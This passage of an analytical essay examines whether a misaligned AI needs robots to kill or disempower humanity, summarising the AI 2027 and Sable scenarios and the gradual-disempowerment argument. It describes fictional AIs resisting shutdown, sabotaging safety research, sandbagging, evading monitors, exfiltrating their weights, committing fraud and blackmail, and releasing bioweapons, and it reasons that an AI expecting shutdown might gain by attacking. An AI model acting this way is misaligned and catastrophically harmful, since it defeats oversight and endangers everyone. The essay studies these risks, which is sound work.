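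The robots are the weakest part of the scenario. A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen may not be able to climb onto a roof, remove a solar panel and carry it home, or repair another robot's hand. If there were only two robots, one bad fall might end the project. A skeptic thought that even ten thousand robots would have difficulty lasting more than a few years and eventually making new chips. The reply was that these robots would have a whole planet of abandoned equipment, including spare parts for themselves.

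The scenario also assumes that every human is already dead. RAND's study suggests that isolated communities would survive most disasters. A handful of survivors with hammers could destroy two robots and a solar panel, and an AI that could barely keep itself running would struggle to hunt them down.

Still, the thought experiment shows that Cotra's definition requires more than an AI would need in order to take the risk. The definition requires an AI to be able to grow indefinitely, but an AI could survive the first few years on what people had left behind and learn the rest later. If this is feasible, the protection described in the upkeep argument could end well before anyone had automated a mine or a chip factory.

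### Which AIs the argument would restrain

The prospect of losing electricity can restrain an AI only if it cares about its own survival and knows that it depends on people. AI Impacts' argument concerns an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might not have such goals, but replies that an AI without them would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. However, some humans kill others and then themselves, and an AI could do something similar, perhaps because a malicious person had told it to.

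An AI could also misjudge its situation. Cotra expects a period in which people still do some tasks and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. An AI might be unsure too, and might overestimate its abilities. Anthropic found that during the break-ins of 2026 its models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so we should not assume that a capable AI will judge its circumstances carefully before it acts.

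Even an AI that understood everything might not wait. Suppose it thinks it has a 20 percent chance of surviving without people, but only a 10 percent chance of avoiding replacement by its developers if it does nothing. If it cared only about its own survival, it would do better to attack. The upkeep argument assumes that waiting is safer, which may not be true for an AI that expects its developers to shut it down soon.

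A reader criticised AI Impacts's post for overlooking partial solutions by not considering these problems from the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve them. The criticism is reasonable, since the post mostly assumes that an AI must copy the supply chain in full. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile chips, choose a site with its own power supply, and encourage people to build more robots. But these preparations take time, and a larger stockpile would give people more chance to ask what it was for.

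## Two scenarios in which people build the robots: AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

An AI that depends on human workers can make itself useful and wait for people to build the machines that will replace those workers, so it doesn't have to stockpile parts in secret. Two well-known scenarios from 2025 rely on this strategy. In both, the AI can at first act only through computers, and it avoids an open fight while people still run the power stations and data centres it needs.

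*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his coauthors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and in the one called "race", every human dies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a scenario about an AI called Sable. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

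### The vote to keep Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, the fictional US company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing its research by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model if it stays and appears trustworthy.

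The company soon has reason to suspect Agent-4. An older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

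At this point people still do all the physical work and could easily stop Agent-4. Officials and the company have already agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. If two committee members had voted differently, OpenBrain would have set Agent-4 aside. The story's other ending branches off at this vote, and in it humans stay in control. The AI's secret partly comes out, but its plan survives because nobody can prove the case against it and OpenBrain would lose a lot by stopping.

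### A trusted adviser

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access talk to it for hours every day. Agent-5 considers an open coup but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it works through ordinary politics, trading favours and adjusting its advice, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

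AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the step easier to believe, because the experiments on AI persuasion found effects that mostly faded within months. A lobbyist can renew the effect every day, and Agent-5 is telling OpenBrain and the White House what they already want to hear, that they can win the race with China.

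The story describes this December as probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The date is surprising because there is no robot workforce yet. Technicians could still cut the power, and would be able to for at least another year, but no one in authority is still willing to order it. A reader can accept the story's whole account of Agent-5's abilities and still doubt this political claim. The United States will hold a presidential election in November 2028, for example, and a candidate could campaign on switching the system off.

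### A million robots a month

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Investors provide trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and build the factories, with Agent-5 directing every detail of the work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

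These are the workers with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discussed, now working in a war economy. Lee's objections about permits and suspicious officials are weak here, because the government has asked for the factories and waived the permits. The workers know they are making robots and weapons but not whose goals the machines will serve, and good wages and an apparent threat from China give them reasons not to ask. A mass refusal could still stop the construction, but no group of workers in the story has a reason to start one.

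The speed is harder to accept, because a million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 240 times Counterpoint's forecast for humanoid shipments in 2026, although the robots in the story are not all humanoids. Twelve million a year is also more than Denain and Rivière's fast scenario reaches two years later.

*AI 2027* defends its figure by citing the conversion of car factories during the Second World War. It adds that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and estimates that a robot economy run by superintelligent planners would double in about a year even without outside trade. At that rate, the factories would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If one robot can do one person's job, that is at least the same order of magnitude as Cotra's guess at the workforce behind today's AI.

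### The treaty and the killing

The American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but both aim to avoid a war with each other. In 2029 they arrange a peace agreement under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Governments believe that it serves humanity, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Most people now live on a generous basic income, and those who still have jobs do work that mostly makes no difference, so a strike would achieve nothing.

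By 2030 the robot economy needs the land that people live on. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI does this "once a sufficient number of robots have been built".

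Before it kills anyone, Consensus-1 therefore meets RAND's requirement that it be able to operate without human maintainers. Its drones can also reach the isolated communities that would survive a pandemic.

### What the authors now expect

The title of AI 2027 is misleading about the forecast. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030.

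The forecast dates have since moved both later and earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

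These forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the possibility that people decide to slow down, which is the main point in dispute here. They also concern software, while the zones and robot factories don't appear in the scenario until 2028. *AI 2027* warns that everything after 2026 is much less grounded than the earlier part. The scenario also included a political prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that this doesn't seem to have happened.

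### Sable's money and helpers

Galvanic, a fictional company, runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics. According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's reasoning changes so much during the night that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise thoughts of escape. Sable also shapes its own training by repeating certain thoughts while solving problems, so that Galvanic reinforces those thoughts along with whatever led to the solutions. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book appeared, but holds back to avoid attention.

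Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on their networks begin to cooperate, steal the file that contains the model, and gain the use of 2,000 chips through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. People still do all the physical work. Either Galvanic or the owners of the chips could stop Sable if they knew what it was doing.

Over the next two months, Sable acquires money and human helpers. It works as a remote freelancer, using generated video to get through job interviews. It also befriends lonely people, runs scams and supplies tools to criminals. A human intermediary puts some advanced robots in a remote barn for it. To gain access to biological laboratories, Sable bribes researchers, funds questionable labs abroad and promotes laboratory automation.

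Most of these steps resemble things that people or AI systems have already done separately, such as stealing cryptocurrency, hiring strangers and forming attachments with users. The story assumes that one AI could do all of them at once, in many countries, without a serious mistake, but real AI agents have so far been careless. The barn would be easier to arrange, since a landlord and a delivery driver wouldn't need an explanation for a few machines.

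### A disaster that makes people need the AI

About five months after the release, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build a competing AI. It sabotages rival companies, but it cannot reach some military laboratories that keep their computers off the internet. Sable wants to weaken humanity without losing the workers who maintain its hardware, which is why, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, it does not release a virus that kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares thus accept that the upkeep argument limits what their AI can do.

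Sable's solution is a virus that causes cold-like symptoms and, a month later, about twelve kinds of cancer. It escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco. The researcher who made it says his AI had suggested a virus that would cure several diseases, so by his account he was an unwitting intermediary. Curing the cancers requires a different treatment for each patient, which a small version of Sable can design after analyzing the patient's genome for an hour. Governments devote every available chip to running this version.

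People could still physically shut Sable down at this point, but nobody would, because the immediate result would be the deaths of patients waiting for a cure. Suppose that each analysis takes one chip for an hour and the world has 10 million suitable chips. Treating 8.2 billion people once would take about 34 days of continuous work, and the work would never end because the cancers come back.

Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population is dead, which would be about 820 million people. SuperSummary reports that the gaps in the workforce end all resistance to automation. Factories begin making humanoid robots to replace the dead, and they make more as more people die. Three years after Sable left the laboratory, it learns to redesign itself safely, becomes far more intelligent, and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. It then kills the remaining humans directly, or they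 die as a side effect when its power plants boil the oceans.

The AIs in *AI 2027* harm almost nobody until the robots are ready. Sable attacks before then, but it chooses a weapon that leaves most of the workforce alive and dependent on Sable.

### Whether Sable needs the plot twists

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is comparing a rival story with his own. He calls the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic". He objects most to the new technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips, because it turns a safe AI into a dangerous one overnight and the book does little to justify it. He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are still responding to critics from 2005, who expected people to be too careful to hand the economy to an AI. He thinks people will hand it over even without a plague, because doing so makes money.

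The technique may matter less than he suggests. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video version without it, in which Sable reasons in ordinary text, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, so the story doesn't need the technique, but this doesn't show that the story is likely.

SuperSummary says that Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction, and compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which will certainly win, though nobody can foresee its moves. The book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, describes the plot as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and says a faster one could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

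The chess comparison leaves out physical work. Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI without robots starts with almost no physical resources. Strong human players can sometimes beat the best chess programs if the program starts without its queen. The waiting strategy is meant to remove the AI's handicap before the conflict begins, so the comparison is fair only if the strategy succeeds.

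### Ordinary robots or tiny machines

Sable ends up with self-copying molecular machines. Some people doubt that anyone could build these, so they find the whole argument about extinction unconvincing. One reply in online debates is that an AI would not need them. To kill everyone and survive, it would need machinery that runs without people, but ordinary robots would be enough.

In that version, an AI of limited intelligence takes over one country through a human leader who follows its advice. It spends about a year building robots that can build more robots, and the main difficulty is building chip factories. Then it attacks the rest of the world with several diseases at once, uses nuclear weapons against hardened bunkers, and sends drones after the survivors.

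With molecular machines, an AI could work secretly in a laboratory and become independent of people within weeks. A robot economy needs mines, factories and power stations, which other countries would see. Leaving out molecular machines to make the scenario more believable therefore makes the building stage longer and riskier for the AI. However, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the book's website, suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

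The same page points out that an AI might not have to arrange for any robots to be built. The longer it takes for AI to become very capable, the more robots people will already have built for their own purposes, "waiting to be taken control of". If Lee is right that robots are decades away from replacing human workers, an AI that arrived soon would find few robots worth taking over. It would also have to hack products from many companies, some of which might have manual overrides or no internet connection. This would be easier for an AI that already ran the manufacturers' software.

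### Reasons people would keep building

The waiting strategy requires people to keep building robots for years, and they have strong reasons to do so. A company that replaces expensive labour with cheap machines can undercut its competitors, and in *AI 2027* investors in the first zones become trillionaires. Humanoid production grew in 2026 without a scheming AI encouraging it, so an AI that wanted robots could mostly leave people to build them.

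Military rivalry gives people another reason to build the robots. A government that stopped building would fear that its enemy had not, and each country's AI could supply frightening intelligence about the other. Such a race is plausible between the United States and China, but it also gives outsiders a motive to interfere. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that China might consider attacking American data centres if it expected to lose the race by a few months. A rival that feared the robot factories might bomb them without knowing or caring whether the AI was misaligned.

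### What waiting costs the AI

The longer the AI waits, the more likely it is that somebody will find proof of its plan. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5 percent a month, starting in September 2027. The plan then has an 86 percent chance of staying hidden for the three months until December, when people lose control in the story. If people could still shut the AI down until the end of 2029, the plan would have to stay hidden for 27 months, and the chance of that is 25 percent. The odds therefore depend heavily on the date when a shutdown stops being politically possible, which is the part of the scenario with the least evidence behind it.

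An AI that waits may also be replaced. OpenAI retired GPT-4o 21 months after releasing it, and nearly three years pass between Agent-4's first appearance and the killing. An AI with a plan that long has to pass its goals on to its successor. Agent-4 does this by designing Agent-5, and Sable does it by breaking into Galvanic and overwriting the next model with a version of its own.

Both stories treat keeping an AI's goals intact when it redesigns itself or builds a successor as a serious technical problem. Sable puts off redesigning itself for three years because it cannot yet do so without changing what it wants. Human researchers have not learned to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and Agent-4 has to learn how in a few months, while the company watches. AI 2027 makes this more believable by giving Agent-4 hundreds of thousands of very fast researchers. But if Agent-4 failed, Agent-5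 might have goals of its own and no reason to carry out Agent-4's plan.

Other companies' models are a further risk to a misaligned AI. The Chinese AI in *AI 2027* recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. That is a reasonable choice for an AI that is also misaligned, but one that did what its developers wanted would tell them, and they would have strong reasons to publicise the news. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable releases the virus before it has a robot workforce because it fears competitors it cannot sabotage.

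Construction on this scale is impossible to hide, but the AI in *AI 2027* needs to hide only what the robots are for. People would see the factories for at least a year before the robots could replace human workers, and could use that time to insist on separate control systems, independent off switches or a limit on the number of robots. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, an essay by a critic of the scenario, finds the scenario's account of greed and political surrender plausible but argues that society can prevent the robots from being built. The essay underrates how hard this would be in an arms race, when each side expects the other to cheat. Still, inspectors can count factories, so these are easier to monitor than an AI's goals, which nobody can yet inspect reliably.

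### Whether these are digital-only catastrophes

The answer depends on which part of each story one asks about.

| | *AI 2027* | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| When people lose control | Around the end of 2027, through influence over leaders | Gradually, as they come to depend on its cures |
| Who does the physical work then | People | Mostly people |
| First mass deaths | Mid-2030, after robots can replace workers | Within six months of the outbreak, before the android factories |
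| Death of the last humans | Soon afterwards, by drones | After the AI has machines that need no people |

Sable's plague is a case of mass harm with digital-only delegation. A scientist does the laboratory work, and the disease spreads through ordinary contact between people and kills 820 million of them without a robot army. In both stories, extinction comes later, and only once machines can keep the AI running. Both scenarios match RAND and Lee on what extinction requires, but differ from them on whether people would supply it.

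It is harder to say whether permanent disempowerment requires robots. In *AI 2027*, people lose control while the AI has only digital power, but the loss is not yet permanent. Workers could still cut off the data centres or refuse to build the factories, if enough of them saw a reason to, until robots take away that option. If nobody ever built the robots, the story would need another explanation, not necessarily an AI plot, for why people never took back control.

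## Losing control while people still do the physical work: the gradual disempowerment argument

Agent-4 and Sable both plan to take control from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning it. In this account, companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because each gains by doing so, and eventually nobody can reverse it. People would be permanently disempowered, and Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow.

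Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually replaces almost all human labour. They do not consider a world in which AI does the desk work while people keep driving, building, repairing, nursing and policing. An AI's lack of robots may therefore matter to their argument, even though nobody has to seize anything in it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by such means as voting, striking and boycotting. The more important reason, in their view, is that these systems depend on people. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and the workers spend the money on things they want. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant rights.

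In January 2026, David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects AI to remove that protection. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Profits from AI could put other states in the same position.

Trouble in one system can also spread to the others. A company that replaces its staff with AI may grow richer, spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and then replace more staff. Remedies can backfire too. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they become dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

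Only some of these changes would require physical automation.

| What keeps institutions serving people | How AI could weaken it | Would this take robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and customs need people to spread them | AI produces the news, entertainment and advice | No |
| Officials and judges use their own judgment | AI drafts laws, decides cases and runs offices | No |
| Governments need workers' taxes | Taxes on AI profits replace them | Only where AI replaces physical work |
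| Employers need workers | AI does the work | Yes, for physical jobs |
| Rulers need soldiers and police | AI predicts unrest, and machines suppress it | Yes, for the use of force |

An AI that did only desk work could change what people believe and how governments make decisions while employers and rulers still needed human workers and soldiers. The argument then depends on how much those workers and soldiers could demand in return for their work.

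### If AI took every job that people can do from home

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that about 37 percent of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46 percent of wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60 percent. If AI took over all of these jobs and no others, the income at stake would therefore be roughly 28 percent of GDP.

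| | Jobs people can do from home | All other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | 37% | 63% |
| Share of wages | 46% | 54% |
| Average pay, compared with all jobs | 24% higher | 14% lower |
| Share of GDP | About 28% | About 32% |

People would still do most jobs and earn about a third of national income, far more than in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, where labour's share falls towards zero. But the owners of AI could gain much of the 28 percent of GDP that used to go to desk workers, unless competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. The government would also have to replace the taxes those workers had paid.

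The effect on the remaining workers' pay is less clear. For every 63 people still employed, 37 would have lost their jobs. If many of them retrained as drivers or builders, they would push down wages and make strikers easier to replace. But cheap design and planning could make the electricians who carry out the plans more valuable. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If automation stopped short of physical work, that collapse might not happen.

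The 37 percent is only a rough guide to what AI can replace, because Dingel and Neiman were studying where people could work during the pandemic. They counted most teaching as possible from home, but parents may not accept an AI teacher. In other cases the figure is too low. A doctor has to examine patients in person, but AI could take over much of the diagnosis and paperwork. A self-driving lorry could replace a driver who cannot work from home. Dingel and Neiman also found that poorer countries have fewer jobs that people can do from home, so the same AI would leave more human work there.

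More importantly, these workers' share of wages understates their authority, because the 37 percent includes many of the managers, lawyers and officials who tell everyone else what to do. An AI that replaced them would control far more than 46 percent of the decisions.

### The case that physical workers keep their leverage

A small group of workers can have a lot of power if everything else depends on their work. Power line crews earn a tiny share of national wages, but without them every data centre would eventually lose its electricity. Lorry drivers, dockers and nurses could also do great damage by staying at home, and AI could not do their jobs.

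Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that labour is valuable partly because nobody can seize it. An employer can fire a worker and a government can jail him, but neither can take his ability to work and use it without him. At present, anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup needs many people to cooperate. Hadshar expects AI to remove this need by doing nearly all work. If AI did only desk work, much of the need would remain, because Amazon would still rely on warehouse staff and an invader would still rely on troops.

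Soldiers may be the most important example. Duvenaud points out that if somebody announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. The plotter has to convince many armed people, who may refuse. Duvenaud worries about an army of robots that obeys whoever has the password, but a desk-only AI would not have such an army.

History also gives some reason to expect resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers while their society slides towards disaster. He cites English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that many of those AI displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise.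 In the desk-only case, they would also have potential allies among physical workers, who could shut down a port or a power station.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Their employers could bring in other workers, and the government sent soldiers. His examples are therefore stronger evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will succeed.

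### The case that they lose it

People in North Korea do nearly all of their country's physical work but have almost no say in how it is run. Duvenaud uses the country to show how weak people's control over a state can be. The example also shows that being needed does not guarantee influence, because workers must also be able to act together. A government can prevent this while still relying on their work, as long as it keeps enough police and soldiers on its side.

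AI could make collective action harder in several ordinary ways. Luna has already drawn up shifts for a shop's staff. A similar system at a large utility could put union organisers on different shifts, offer bonuses to the few crews the utility most needed to keep, and send replacement workers to the most urgent repairs. It might do all this merely because its owner had told it to prevent interruptions.

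Suppose a utility has 1,000 field workers and can keep running with 700. A strike needs more than 300 people to succeed, and if only 250 walk out, they lose their wages for nothing, so each worker's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. If AI runs the messaging service, selects the news and answers most people's questions, it can affect those expectations. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let ordinary people have AI systems that helped them organise an effective protest. Workers could still meet in a car park and talk, but it would be hard to coordinate a national strike this way.

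Refusing to pay taxes gives workers even less leverage than striking does. In the United States, employers deduct most workers' income tax before paying them. If software runs the payroll, a worker who wanted to stop the deductions would usually have to persuade his employer or leave the job.

Workers might also have nobody obvious to bargain with. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario with company directors whose share price collapses when they try to overrule their AI, and officials who no longer understand their own systems well enough to change them. A strike might frighten these people but leave them unable to meet the strikers' demands. Each work order or pay slip would look reasonable to the worker who received it, but nobody would see how all the decisions fitted together.

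Soldiers and police are most likely to refuse shocking orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Gradual disempowerment might never require such an order. If a few more decisions moved from officials to software each year, soldiers and police might never have a clear reason to disobey.

### An arrest that takes no persuasion

If a police officer stops a driver, checks his licence and finds a warrant for his arrest on the computer, the officer arrests him. The law and the officer's employer require the officer to treat a valid warrant as an order. The officer has not seen the evidence, does not know the judge and does not need to be convinced that the driver is guilty.

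An AI that controlled the warrant system could have someone arrested without winning the officer's loyalty or even communicating with him. The same applies to a bailiff with an eviction order, a bank clerk who sees that an account is frozen, or a technician told to disconnect a building. The experiments on AI persuasion have little bearing on this kind of power.

The officer can compare the driver's face and date of birth with the record, and he can ask the agency that entered the warrant to confirm it. The US Supreme Court case *Herring v. United States* (2009) shows that such a check can find an error but come too late. A clerk in Alabama told officers that a neighbouring county had an active warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. The neighbouring county's clerk could not find the paper copy, and she learned from the court that it had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier. She raised the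 alarm within about 15 minutes, but the officers had already arrested and searched him.

She found the mistake because the court's records differed from the sheriff's database. If one AI system had maintained both, her call would probably have confirmed the warrant. A useful check therefore needs a source the AI cannot alter, such as a signed paper copy or a judge who remembers the case.

Requiring a judge's signature may not be much of a safeguard if AI also prepares the warrant applications. A judge who had to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. He could reject one with an obvious error, but he would not have time to investigate whether the evidence was real.

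The officer can also refuse, but he might face discipline, and a colleague could make the arrest an hour later. His refusal would matter more if he had to record a reason and somebody independent read all such reports. That person could notice that the warrants had begun to name union organisers or journalists, a pattern no single officer would see.

Following a computer's instructions is often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deference to AI as disempowering only if it distorts people's view of reality, their value judgments or their actions. An officer who relies on an accurate database gives up very little, but the danger is that he would act the same way if the database were wrong.

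### Whether everyone would lose control, or only most people

The main published criticism is that power would probably pass to a few people, rather than all humans losing it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 essay, argues that people who lose their wages may become powerless, but the income from AI will go to its owners, who are human. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The essay finds it implausible that the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Its guess is that, if developers can make AI do what its users intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

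Duvenaud replied in his interview that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as Europe's governments did before the First World War. He also pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. This comparison only partly supports the argument, because the people who gained the wealth were also human.

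In *Gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of the paper, critics argued that shareholders and politicians would at least ask their AI whether they were about to lose power. One defender replied that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Another thought waiting for people to consider the AI's advice would be "organizational suicide" once software could simulate a meeting in seconds.

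That pressure would be weaker while people did the physical work. If a factory takes 18 months to build, a two-day board meeting adds less than half a percent to the schedule. Instant decisions would still be an advantage in share trading and cyber defence, but managers of mines, power stations and railways would have plenty of time to think.

The two sides also use different words for outcomes that most people would experience in much the same way. If a dozen owners permanently controlled AI, nearly everyone would have lost the ability to steer humanity's future, even though humanity as a whole would not have. One commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at about 40 percent, but he included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, so his estimate does not directly contradict the essay's much lower estimate for the disempowerment of everyone.

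In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complained that some readers accept that AI could make people economically irrelevant but avoid considering the consequences for culture and the state, arguing instead about details such as whether machines will ever give better massages. He may be right about those readers, but if machines never learn to do physical work, the economic part of his argument is much weaker.

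Others think the paper is too optimistic. A critic argues in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* that institutions may serve people less well today than the paper suggests. If so, they may already be bad at noticing and correcting mistakes. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the likely result even if AI does what its users want, and considers people unlikely to survive for long. The upkeep argument suggests that people would survive while machines still needed them, but they could still be treated as badly as slaves, whose owners also kept them alive.

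### Whether the loss would be permanent while people could still switch machines off

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of control "effectively irreversible". If people still ran the power stations, they could physically reverse it at any time by cutting power to the data centres. They would need to agree to do so, know what to do next, and accept losing services that ran on AI. They might not have to switch everything off, since a city could take back control of its courts one year and its tax office the next.

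Lost skills would make this harder. Companies and students have little reason to invest in training for work that AI will soon do, so people may stop training as accountants, planners or judges. If careers last 40 years and a profession's members are spread evenly by age, a quarter of them will have retired ten years after the last person joins, and all of them after 40 years. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions will treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People would eventually lack the expertise and social standing to challenge an AI's decisions.

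But people can relearn skills, and have done so after wars and revolutions. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds. A country that had kept human judges and administrators could train others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind economically and lose influence. That is plausible, but the country would not have to be the richest to preserve the knowledge.

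The workers' chance of taking back control also grows over time. If it were only 1 percent in any given year, it would be 63 percent over a century and 95 percent over three. To make disempowerment permanent, something would have to push the yearly chance almost to zero and keep it there. Propaganda, surveillance and dependence might keep it low for decades, but it is hard to be confident that they would work on every future generation of electricians and soldiers.

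Robots that could replace those electricians and soldiers would be a much more reliable barrier to people taking back control. A disempowered public would also struggle to object to the robots, since AI would already be writing the regulations, advising investors and planning the factories. Duvenaud expects a gradual loss of influence, probably followed by a coup or other sudden seizure of power once machines have replaced much of the military. Physical workers would therefore have their best chance of taking back control before the robots arrived, but they might not realise that this chance was temporary.
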